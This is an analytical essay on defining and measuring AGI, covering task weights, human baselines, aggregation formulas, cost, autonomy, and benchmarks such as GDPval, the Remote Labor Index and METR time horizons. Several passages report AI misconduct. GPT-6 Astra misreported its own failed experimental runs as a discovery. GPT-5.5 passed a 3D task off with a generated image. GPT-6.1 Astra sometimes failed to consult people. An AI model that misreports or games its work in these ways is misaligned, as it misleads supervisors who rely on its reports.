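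The ratios in the worked example don't determine percentiles. A score of 1.2 times the median might put a system at the 60th percentile in a trade where workers' results vary widely, or at the 95th in one where they are similar. To place the example system in the grid, someone would need to know how skilled workers' results are distributed in each kind of work.

The grid also shows how much room the charter leaves for interpretation. Morris and colleagues match OpenAI's definition to Exceptional AGI, the 99th percentile, and most older definitions to Competent AGI. But the charter refers only to "humans", and a reader who took this to mean the typical person in each job would place the definition two levels lower.

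Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose several levels of generality, whereas the DeepMind grid has only two columns, "narrow" and "general". At their third level, for example, a system can work across domains that draw on different abilities, such as language, logic and creativity. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, they criticised the grid for treating generality as a binary choice. The criticism applies to the grid more than to the underlying idea, because Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, and that range can be wider or narrower.

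Google DeepMind still does not claim to have reached AGI. Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that chief executive Demis Hassabis said in February that AGI was five to eight years away, partly because current systems were very good at some things and very poor at others. Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026) reports that the company described AGI as close in September. Neither Hassabis nor the company placed a current model in a cell of the grid in these statements.

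### Which tasks count, and for how much

Leaving a task out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Weighting tasks by wages therefore leaves out all unpaid work, such as raising one's own children. Suppose unpaid care became a fifth kind of work in the example, with a fifth of the total weight, and the system could not do it. P would fall from 55% to 44%, and the system would no longer do most of the work. Giving the original four kinds of work equal weights would also change the result, because P would be exactly 50%, which is not "most". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses equal weights, giving 10% to each of the ten mental abilities it tests.

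In *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argue that nobody can make such choices on technical grounds alone. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes behaviour and judges its worth, as "health" does. A definition that counts only economic value assumes that other work is worth less. They find a similar judgement in Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's 2023 claim that the most important parts of AGI already existed. Language models of the time were weak at arithmetic and factual accuracy, so the claim implied that those abilities mattered less, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig did not explain why.

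Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make the same criticism of Levels of AGI, by Morris and colleagues. They point out that it excludes physical tasks even though these are no harder to test than mental ones, and they call the exclusion unexplained. That is a little unfair, because Levels of AGI does say that robots lag behind other AI and that most definitions already leave physical tasks out. Still, slow progress in robotics is a reason to expect machines to pass a physical test late, but it does not show that the test is irrelevant to general intelligence.

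They also object that experts write the standards, while the people whom AI is most likely to harm have little say. A shared standard can also change what it measures, because institutions organise money and labour around it. Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026) similarly argue in *Pathways to AGI* that AI companies' definitions direct attention to particular abilities and lend legitimacy to the companies' existing business models. For example, OpenAI's definition draws attention to paid work, and Google DeepMind's to cognitive tasks.

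Publishing a list of tasks and weights would let other people see the choice and recalculate, though this objection would remain because somebody would still have chosen the list. A nurse who thinks care deserves twice the weight could change one number and report the new P. The phrase "most economically valuable work" doesn't allow this because it specifies no weights.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, also expresses the dependence on weights mathematically. He defines AGI as a relation between a system and four things: a family of tasks, a distribution that gives each task a probability, a way of scoring performance and a budget of resources. One of his conditions, breadth, requires the system to reach a threshold on all but a small share of tasks drawn from the distribution. This has the same form as requiring P to exceed a pass mark. He also requires transfer in order to exclude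 a "bag of independent skills", which the parity share alone would not exclude.

Majumdar proves that the same system can qualify as AGI under one task distribution and fail under another. The proof compares two extreme cases, one where the only task is something the system does well and one where it is something the system does badly. A claim of AGI is therefore incomplete without a distribution, though the proof does not show that reasonable people choosing among realistic sets of tasks would often reach opposite verdicts.

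He also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can overturn the verdict, but he proves something weaker. His argument moves some of the total probability onto a task that the system fails, and it works only if the amount moved is larger than the share of failures that the definition tolerates. A small change is enough when a system has barely passed. In the worked example, moving five points of weight from documents to management would reduce P from 55% to 50%, and the system would fail. With physical work left out, P is 73%, and the shift would have to be more than 23 points. The verdict is easier to overturn when P is closer to the pass mark, so publishing both numbers lets readers judge how fragile it is.

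In *On the "economic definition" of AGI* (2024), the computer scientist Julian Togelius argues that the weights on tasks will shift because work that machines take over becomes less valuable and people find other work. A thousand years ago nearly everyone farmed, and nobody could have imagined a management consultant or a rheumatologist. He finds it preposterous to claim that any technology would be better than people at work they had invented in response to it. He also imagines taking a language model back to the distant past, with a computer and a large battery. It could give advice but could not milk a cow or bring in the harvest, so it would have little economic use. He concludes that the economic definition is relative to a time and a culture.

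In the worked example, if pay for documents and software fell by half after the system arrived, and other pay stayed the same, those two kinds of work would make up 27.5 of the remaining 72.5 units of wages. P would drop from 55% to 38%, and the system would no longer count as doing most valuable work because its success had lowered the pay for the work it does.

The usual reply is to define the standard by the work people did in a fixed year, such as 2025, at that year's wages, so that it stays the same however the economy later changes. Togelius's historical argument is also less decisive than it looks, because the machines that displaced farm workers could each do only a few things. Whether people will always stay ahead depends on whether a machine can learn new jobs as quickly as they can, which is the ability in dispute. But with a fixed date, a system could pass every task on a 2025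 list and be no help with the jobs that people had moved to by 2035.

### Which people set the standard

Fletcher and Vu Khan note that the definitions from Microsoft, OpenAI and Google do not specify the human baseline, and that some discussions seem to compare AI with many people working together. Majumdar argues that the comparison is ill-defined in principle, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed way to combine their abilities. He adds that even a representative person would not be general in his formal sense, because people do badly at tasks that are trivial for a machine, such as large-scale arithmetic.

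The first complaint can be answered in practice by naming a group of people and testing them. The second matters less to a task-parity definition, which can compare results on listed tasks whether or not the people tested meet a mathematician's standard of generality.

Choosing which group to name is harder. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, defends the choice of skilled adults in *Levels of AGI*, arguing that employers look for specialists for most jobs rather than hiring people at random. A random adult has probably never written a legal contract, so a machine could write better ones than that person without matching a specialist.

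The online essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* argues against setting the standard for AGI too high, especially by requiring a machine to do whatever any human can do. Almost every actual person would fail that standard, because it includes everything Einstein could do, even though it sounds like an ordinary human level. The essay proposes calling a machine AGI if it can do what an average person can do at a computer, and reserving "superintelligence" for machines that match the best people. One reader replied that humanity's remarkable achievements are the work of people with unusual abilities, and that years of warnings about AGI referred to machines with those abilities.

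Another reader proposed a compromise, in which AGI would do every computer task as well as a median person who had received a month's training. This reader pointed out that most people in the world do not know the rules of chess, yet everyone would expect AGI to play a passable game. The essay's author accepted the idea but said that the training should suit the task. The machine should also receive the training if it needs it, since neither a person nor a program could know an organisation's confidential procedures in advance.

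Skilled workers suit an economic definition better because they are the people an employer would otherwise pay. The trained median person is closer to the older idea of general intelligence as the ability to learn. Either definition also needs to specify what tools people can use and how much time they have. A reader of Todd's post observed that a mathematician with a pencil is far more capable than one without, and that one with mathematical software is more capable still. More time also makes people more capable. Morris and colleagues leave the question of tools open but suggest basing the choice on real conditions. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, one should compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is how people would otherwise drive.

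### The pass mark and the rule for combining results

The word "most" suggests more than half, but people have read it in other ways. Todd interprets the charter to mean that an employer would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses an "Economic Turing Test". As Fletcher and Vu Khan describe it, an AI agent passes for a job if it does the work and the employer decides to hire it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann's threshold for "transformative AI", a term he prefers to AGI, is passing for 50% of "money-weighted" jobs. The example system would meet that threshold if employers hired it wherever it matched the median worker. It would fall short of the 80% that Marcus remembers OpenAI suggesting, even if physical work were excluded.

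Levels of AGI gives no exact figure for the share of tasks a system must pass to count as general. Morris and colleagues write that passing the majority of a suitable benchmark can be enough at a given level, but they also expect the required share to be very high, which is a quite different standard. They think it will probably be below 100% because people have general intelligence without being consistently good at every task.

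A pass mark on P treats each task as passed or failed. The alternative is to combine the scores themselves. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) arranges the common ways of doing this in a single family, which for weighted tasks has the form

M = (Σ wᵢ · rᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

where rᵢ is the system's score divided by the baseline, and the exponent p controls how far strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary weighted average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together after raising each one to the power of its weight. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores more heavily. As p falls without limit, only the weakest score matters.

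Here is how the example system does, where 1 means parity with the median worker:

| Rule | All work | Without physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.90 | 1.16 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 0.60 | 1.09 |
| Weighted harmonic mean | 0.31 | 1.01 |
| Weakest link | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The average is the easiest standard to meet because surplus skill in one area makes up for a gap in another. If its score for documents and analysis rose from 1.5 to 1.85, the system would reach parity on average, with a score of 1 over all work, while remaining almost useless at a quarter of the economy. A definition can prevent this by capping each score at 1, which would reduce the original average from 0.90 to about 0.70.

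At the other extreme, the weakest-link rule takes the lowest score as the total, so it allows no compensation. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* warns that this is often impractical, because the total does not change until the worst score improves. A developer could double the system's ability at management and see no change in the total. Majumdar objects that anyone who can add a task to the list can determine the result by choosing one the system does badly enough. He also proves that the weakest score equals the lowest average that any choice of weights could produce. The rule therefore removes the need to agree on weights, but it makes the choice of tasks much more important.

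*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) combines the two approaches. It groups tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and tool use, scores each family by its worst result, and sets a separate threshold for each family. A system reaches a level only by passing all of its thresholds, so excellent reasoning cannot make up for poor memory. Because each family keeps its own score, it is easy to see where a system failed.

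The right rule depends on whether the tasks can be done separately. If an employer can give documents to a machine and leave management to people, the parity share is informative. When a job needs several abilities at once, the machine's weakest ability may determine whether it can do the job at all. For example, writing superb reports does not make up for a project manager's inability to keep track of a project for more than a day.

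### Cost and autonomy

Under the parity share, a system can count as equal to a worker even if it costs a hundred times as much. The charter does not mention cost either. One of the milestones Todd would rather discuss than AGI is an AI that does most economically important remote work for no more than a skilled human costs. He excludes tasks whose value depends on a person having done them, such as some kinds of art. Adding a cost condition to the formula would change the bracketed term to 1[sᵢ ≥ hᵢ and cᵢ ≤ kᵢ], where cᵢ is the system's cost for the task and kᵢ is the worker's. With this condition, P would fall to 30% if the example system wrote better software than the median programmer but cost more.

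In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) objects that definitions of this kind mix a claim about ability with the economics of deployment. A machine can displace workers because it is cheap and easy to copy, without matching any of their cognitive abilities. It can also match people in areas where no labour market exists. He argues that economic value is not a property of cognition, so presenting it as a direct measure of cognition requires further argument.

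Suppose the system in the example does management at 0.6 of the median worker's level but for a twentieth of the salary. Many firms might accept worse management at that price. The system could then take over work that accounts for 75% of wages while the parity share stayed at 55%. Measuring AGI by displaced wages would therefore overstate the system's capability.

Aguilera Briones also gives the best defence of the economic approach: AGI matters largely because of its effect on work, so a definition based on work measures what matters to society. He accepts this argument for forecasts of the effect on jobs. Levels of AGI separates ability from effect on jobs by requiring only that a system could do the tasks. A definition could do the same by reporting P with and without the cost condition. The difference between the two figures would show how much work machines can match but not yet at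 a low enough cost.

The condition on autonomy affects scores, since a system may reach 1.2 when a person corrects it every few minutes and 0.7 when left alone. Levels of AGI treats autonomy as a separate scale. At the lowest level, people do everything themselves. At successive levels, AI is a tool that a person fully controls, a consultant that acts when called on, a collaborator on equal terms, an expert that leads while a person guides it, and an agent that works entirely by itself. Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to become likely only with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. But they treat it as a choice, because people might still decide to supervise a system capable of working alone. Their fully autonomous agent would also consult a person when appropriate, which GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes failed to do in OpenAI's tests.

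A system's performance also depends on how people use it. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it drew better than most people, but thought it might be only Competent in practice, since most users did not know how to phrase their requests. A score that specialists obtain in a laboratory may therefore overstate how well the system would perform for an ordinary employer.

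### A definition that someone could check

Most of the objections lose some of their force once a definition specifies its terms. It might require, for example, that a system match the median experienced worker, with that worker's usual tools and hours, on tasks that accounted for at least 90% of wages in 2025, without supervision and at no greater cost. People could dispute each of these requirements and still agree, given the same tests, on whether a system meets them.

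Aguilera Briones reports that forecasters and AI risk researchers commonly use a threshold of this sort, which requires that AI be able to automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025, whether or not employers do so. Fixing the year avoids Togelius's objection about moving weights, and asking only whether automation is feasible separates ability from adoption. But Aguilera Briones doubts that anyone could tell whether automation is feasible without trying it in real workplaces, and those trials would bring back the legal and commercial obstacles that the definition was meant to set aside.

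He also graded definitions as low, partial or high on five criteria: whether people could turn the definition into an agreed test, and whether it requires breadth, takes a clear position on autonomy, specifies the standard of comparison, and keeps a stable meaning over time. OpenAI's charter received "partial" on all five. Levels of AGI received "high" for breadth and autonomy and "partial" for the rest, largely because it has no finished benchmark. These are one author's judgements, as he acknowledges, and at least one is questionable. He marks the charter down for not stating its position on autonomy, but its definition begins with the words "highly autonomous" and doesn't specify how much autonomy that requires.

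A definition can be checkable and still be poor. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn that into $1 million over several months. Anyone with access to the account could check the result, but Morris and colleagues consider the test narrower than OpenAI's definition. They also worry that a machine aiming only for profit may pursue it in ways nobody wants.

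They also want a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding tasks, because no list could include everything a general system might do. Adding tasks makes it harder for developers to prepare a system for the test, but it also makes results less comparable than they would be with a fixed date. Aguilera Briones's criterion of stability suggests a way to keep some of both advantages. Testers would publish each version in advance, record the changes, and never apply a new version to results that people already know. A system could then pass the 2025 list and later fail the 2030 one, and the failure would be informative because the new list would contain work that nobody had prepared the system for.

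## From tests of tasks to whole jobs

A list of paid tasks that outsiders can inspect already exists in rough form. In September 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, a benchmark in which professionals compare a model's work with that of someone in their own occupation. The Remote Labor Index, released a month later, uses whole freelance projects, and evaluators decide whether a client would accept the result. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compared the two for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In February 2026 the best model on GDPval won or tied 74% of the comparisons, while the best model on the Remote Labor Index completed 4% of the projects. Both benchmarks cover paid work at a computer, but AGI as OpenAI defines it looks much closer when judged by GDPval than by the Remote Labor Index.

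### GDPval

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector, they looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with important and frequent tasks weighted more heavily. GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's own models, classified the tasks as digital or not. This left 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

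Workers in those occupations, who averaged 14 years of experience, then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. They based each task on work they had done and supplied a finished example. In one task, the model acts as an account manager at a medical equipment maker and has to prepare a client's quote as a spreadsheet, following standards it must find online. The average task takes an expert seven hours.

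OpenAI based the published scores on a subset of 220 tasks. A grader from the occupation being tested sees the request, any reference files, and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranks the work. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. Graders could sometimes guess which work came from a machine, because Claude tended to write in the first person and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. They agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so some of the variation in scores reflects differences in professional taste.

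In the first round, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. Infobae reports 12.4% for GPT-4o, released a little over a year earlier, and 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking in December 2025. Brand and Burnham report 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro, made up of 60% wins and 14% ties. Only the wins would count on a strict reading of "outperform".

These percentages differ from the parity share P, the fraction of work on which a system reaches the human baseline. Two equally good accountants would each win about half of their comparisons, so a model that wins half could be as good as the expert at everything, which would make P 100%. A model with the same score could also win every comparison on half of the tasks and lose all the others, which would make P 50% if the tasks had equal weight.

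According to Infobae, the firm Artificial Analysis, which runs its own version of the benchmark, stopped anchoring its scale to a human professional in September 2026 and anchored it to an AI model instead. Such a scale can rank models, but it doesn't show how close any of them comes to a human worker's performance.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to selecting domains by their share of GDP, because AI's effects are so uneven and many tasks are not worth the price of the best models. Their benchmark, GDPx, covers eleven fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This selection makes sense for tracking where an expensive model will matter first, but it would be a poor test of a definition that refers to *most* valuable work, because such a definition has to include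 sectors where progress is slow.

Within GDPval's 44 occupations, Patwardhan and colleagues excluded physical work and tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge, proprietary software, or communication between people. The model receives all the information it needs at the start and has one attempt. At work, people can spend much of their effort finding out what somebody wants, and the models did worse when the instructions contained less context.

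### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects by buying samples of past work from freelancers on the platform Upwork and adding some projects from elsewhere. Each project has a brief, the necessary files and the professional's finished work. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, though half took less than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. One project is to make a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five short animations showing their features.

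Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether it satisfies the brief at least as well, so that "a reasonable client" would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*. The best system in the first round, an AI agent called Manus, reached 2.5%, while GPT-5 reached 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%.

Many of the failures were basic. Evaluators judged 45.6% of the submissions to be of poor quality and 35.7% to be incomplete, and they found damaged or unusable files in 17.6%. Some submissions had more than one of these faults. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. The successes included sound effects for a retro video game, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

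The benchmark also shows how much the choice of weights can matter. Manus completed projects worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, which is about half its completion rate by number of projects.

Scores rose quickly in 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best result of 15.8%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, more than six times the original record set less than a year earlier. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Fable 5 also leads the table in *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, which Scale Labs, the benchmark's co-developer, maintains.

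Part of the rise came from a better harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. Brand and Burnham report that the first evaluations allowed one hour per project and supplied little of the relevant software. By the time of the Fable 5 test, models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised each draft. The better harness can't explain the whole increase, because Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 with the same tools. However, Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two models.

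The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, which would have made the test much cheaper. The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did. One submission shows how this could happen. GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. It made a crude model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture, instead of producing one from the model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current AI is bad at operating that sort of software.

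Even a perfect score would not show that AI could do all remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out tutoring and other work with clients, teamwork such as project management, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

### Why a model can win tasks and fail projects

The two benchmarks test different kinds of work. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks that usually produce documents or spreadsheets. The Remote Labor Index focuses heavily on design, video, audio and 3D models, partly because evaluators needed to see or hear the result in a web browser. Brand and Burnham note that AI models are generally weaker at such work than at text. Some of the gap between 74% and 4% therefore comes from the choice of tasks, and a freelance benchmark of reports would probably have produced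 higher scores.

Another likely reason is that a project requires many things to go right. Suppose a project has ten parts and a model has an independent 75% chance of doing each one acceptably. The model would complete the whole project only 5.6% of the time (0.75¹⁰), but it would average 75% on a benchmark that scored the parts separately.

The Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates stayed level or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed for a project increased, whereas they would have fallen if errors simply accumulated in this way. Current models could finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. Results on the benchmark APEX-Agents also suggest that longer tasks are not necessarily harder for models. Its tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law take experts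 about two hours, compared with seven for GDPval's, but the best score in February was only 30%. This comparison is weaker evidence, because its developers had revised the APEX-Agents tasks to make them harder for models.

These results fit a jagged profile, in which a model performs far above the human level on some tasks and far below it on others that seem no harder. On GDPval, a model that cannot check page layout may lose the tasks where layout matters and win the rest. If a freelance client wants a finished brochure, the same weakness can ruin otherwise good work. Whether a project includes something the model cannot do matters more than the project's length.

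Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found a similar pattern in ordinary office work. They gave AI models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they would apply to an employee. The test covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but someone would have had to reject or revise every piece of work.

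In one case GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important discovery about the models. Its summary could have badly misled a supervisor who read nothing else, even if most of the experiment was sound.

Epoch repeated the test with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard for an employee. But the set of tasks is somewhat biased against machines. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers remove each task once a machine can do it, the remaining tasks will always look impossible to automate.

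Brand and Burnham conclude that AI systems that score high on benchmarks of isolated tasks would change jobs without eliminating them. People would spend less time producing documents and more time deciding what to ask for and checking the results, as many programmers already do. That would be a large change, but such systems would not be the "highly autonomous" ones the charter describes.

### Training for the job first

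The computer scientist Andrew Ng proposed a test that covers more of a job, the Turing-AGI Test, in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026). The candidate is either an AI system or a skilled professional with a computer, an internet connection and ordinary software such as Zoom. A judge plans several days of work. For example, the candidate might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, receiving feedback throughout. An AI system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

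The judge can choose any work and does not reveal it beforehand. Ng argues that when developers know a test's questions, they end up tuning their models to them, at least indirectly. He also thinks a fixed set of questions measures only a narrow part of intelligence, whereas a judge who can ask for anything can find out how broad a system's knowledge is.

Ng's test requires the candidate to learn the job, deal with other people and respond to criticism, all of which GDPval and the Remote Labor Index exclude. MIRI's proposal to have machines sit vocational exams also covered many occupations, but an exam only samples what somebody already knows. Ng's candidate works under conditions much closer to a new employee's.

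Ng does not say how many jobs a system must pass. A judge who chose call-centre work might pass a system that would fail as a bookkeeper, so one success would show little about most economically valuable work. Testing hundreds of occupations would solve this problem but would take a long time. A Remote Labor Index evaluator takes about 11 minutes to judge a project, while Ng's judge would need days for each job. Ng has proposed a competition, and thinks it would be useful even if every AI system failed, because the result would reduce the hype about AGI.

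### Real tasks inside AI companies

Companies that build AI can observe how well it does work their staff need done. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technologist and author Ramez Naam used such data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work.

His main target is METR's time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take a person. A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds a given share of the time. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. Infobae reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%.

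Naam found that AI succeeded 80% of the time on internal research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. He adds that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's figure rose far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did.

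Part of this gap comes from how METR times its tasks. As Naam acknowledges, METR's figures reflect how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and METR recognised that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. An AI company's own researchers are such experts. Even if they were ten times faster, the benchmark estimates would still be three or four times too long. METR's horizon is usually said to double every four months, so this would mean a delay of about seven or eight months. The slow growth since June is better evidence for Naam's view, though five months is a short period to base a trend on.

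OpenAI's November data also look better at a lower standard of reliability. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents working without human intervention completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Someone who can check results easily might delegate the two-to-four-hour tasks and accept that about half will fail. If a mistake is expensive or hard to spot, Naam's 80% is the more useful standard, and may be too low.

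In the same data, agents' success rates vary widely within a single occupation. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs but in only 25% when writing the software that serves models to users. TechRadar also reports that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that need substantial correction, so someone still has to review it.

METR has been changing its tests to address such limits. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present its November results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. In another,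 models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models may be weak at open-ended work because of how developers train them. Part of that training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and receives a reward for success. This works well for mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where the result may take months to appear and experts may disagree about it. Benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to check, so they tend to measure AI where it has improved most.

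METR had a related reservation about its review of Anthropic, published on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But METR warned that the index behind this estimate covers easily checked tasks and might overstate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index might also understate the improvement if automating more research speeds up progress further.

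### Mollick's trials, and work away from the computer

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, had early access to Claude Fable 5.2 and described his trials of it in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, in November 2026. For these trials, he counted an AI as AGI if it could match most human experts on most of the intellectual work people can do at a computer. By that standard, he considered the model "almost" AGI, a condition he usually calls "Jagged AGI".

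Several of the results impressed Mollick. Given a single request, Fable 5.2 worked out how to control a tiny keyboard that had no public instructions for doing so and wrote six games for it. It also compared 22 business ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had presented the plan at the end of a semester.

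But he stopped the experiment before the model could run the business, because he worried that it would take customers' money without providing a good service. Writing a convincing plan is one task, whereas running the company would involve sales, customers and problems that weren't in the plan. He thought he could make a real attempt with a few hours of human work each week, but that AI probably cannot yet run a business consistently by itself.

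The research trial also did not produce a finished result. Fable 5.2 chose a question about the cost of registering a company, found data, and estimated that registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1. Mollick spent less than an hour on a project that he thinks would have taken people months. The paper was 182 pages long because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never removed anything. Mollick had also asked the model to register its plans publicly in advance, which it failed to do, and no human had fully checked the results.

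One enthusiast ran these trials without a human competitor or a blind comparison, so they cannot establish parity. They do show where a person was still needed. When Mollick asked for a website recreating a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, the first version was accurate but dull. Mollick had to find the problems himself, though the model could correct each one in minutes once he pointed it out. He wasn't sure whether to blame the model's taste or his own instructions.

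Mollick also points out that his definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. A nurse, for example, writes notes on a computer but also turns patients over in bed. A system could match experts at all of a nurse's computer work and still be unable to replace the nurse.

Robots might fill part of this gap, but they currently cost too much. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that existing robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, which make up 34% of working hours, though mostly in limited settings. They are cheap enough to compete with people for only 0.3% of job tasks. If prices fall as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. A task-parity definition that ignores cost could therefore count much physical work that no employer has reason to automate.

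### Weak links

In software, AI that matches workers on individual tasks has so far raised output much less than proportionally. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in a 2026 study that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while software releases rose by only 30%. According to MIT Sloan's account of the study, downloads did not rise correspondingly.

Economists have a general explanation called the weak-link argument. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed a version of it for AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). Many tasks complement one another, so more of one is worth little without more of the others. A software release needs code, but someone also has to decide what to build, test it and check that it is safe. When machines make code abundant, the remaining tasks limit how much software a company can release.

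Suppose a product requires ten hours of work and machines take over nine of them, instantly and at no cost. One hour of human work remains for each product, so the same staff can make at most ten times as many. If the machines take over a share *a* of the original hours, the limit is

maximum increase in output per worker = 1 / (1 − *a*)

| Share of working hours that machines take over | Most that output per worker can become |
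|---|---|
| 51% | about 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | no limit set by human labour |

A system that automates 51% of working hours does "most" of the work but at best doubles output. Going from 90% to 99% raises the limit on output from 10 to 100 times the original level, even though it automates far fewer hours than the first 51%. At 100%, human labour would no longer limit production, but energy, materials and machines still would. The economic effects of automating "most tasks" and "all tasks" could therefore be extremely different.

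The calculation is generous in one respect, because it assumes that workers can move to whatever tasks remain. If nine people write code and one person approves it, automating the coding does not increase output unless some of the nine can learn to approve code. Otherwise, the company would save nine salaries and release the same amount of software.

It may be too pessimistic in another respect, because customers can change what they buy. If software becomes almost free and nursing stays expensive, people may use software for some things they used to pay a person to do. Output would then rise by more than the table shows. The limit is firm only where the remaining work is essential and nothing can replace it.

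The same reasoning applies to the software study. If coding originally took about 36% of the time behind a release, making it 2.8 times as fast and changing nothing else would raise releases by 30%. This is only a rough illustration, because the 180% increase in coding activity is the top of a range, and part of that increase may come from AI writing more code than a task needs. Downloads did not rise, which also suggests that some of the additional releases were not worth much to anyone.

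METR's review of Anthropic found a similar gap. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR estimated that the company as a whole was progressing only about twice as fast as before. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because employees answered without much thought and because one person's speed is not the same as the company's. Weak links would produce this kind of gap even if the employees were right about their own tasks.

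Weak links are also a reason to expect the shift in weights that Togelius predicted, because the tasks people still do can take up a growing share of wages.

### Every task or every occupation?

In surveys of AI researchers, forecasts depend strongly on whether a question mentions tasks or occupations. AI Impacts asks about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It also asks about "full automation of labor", which arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable when people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

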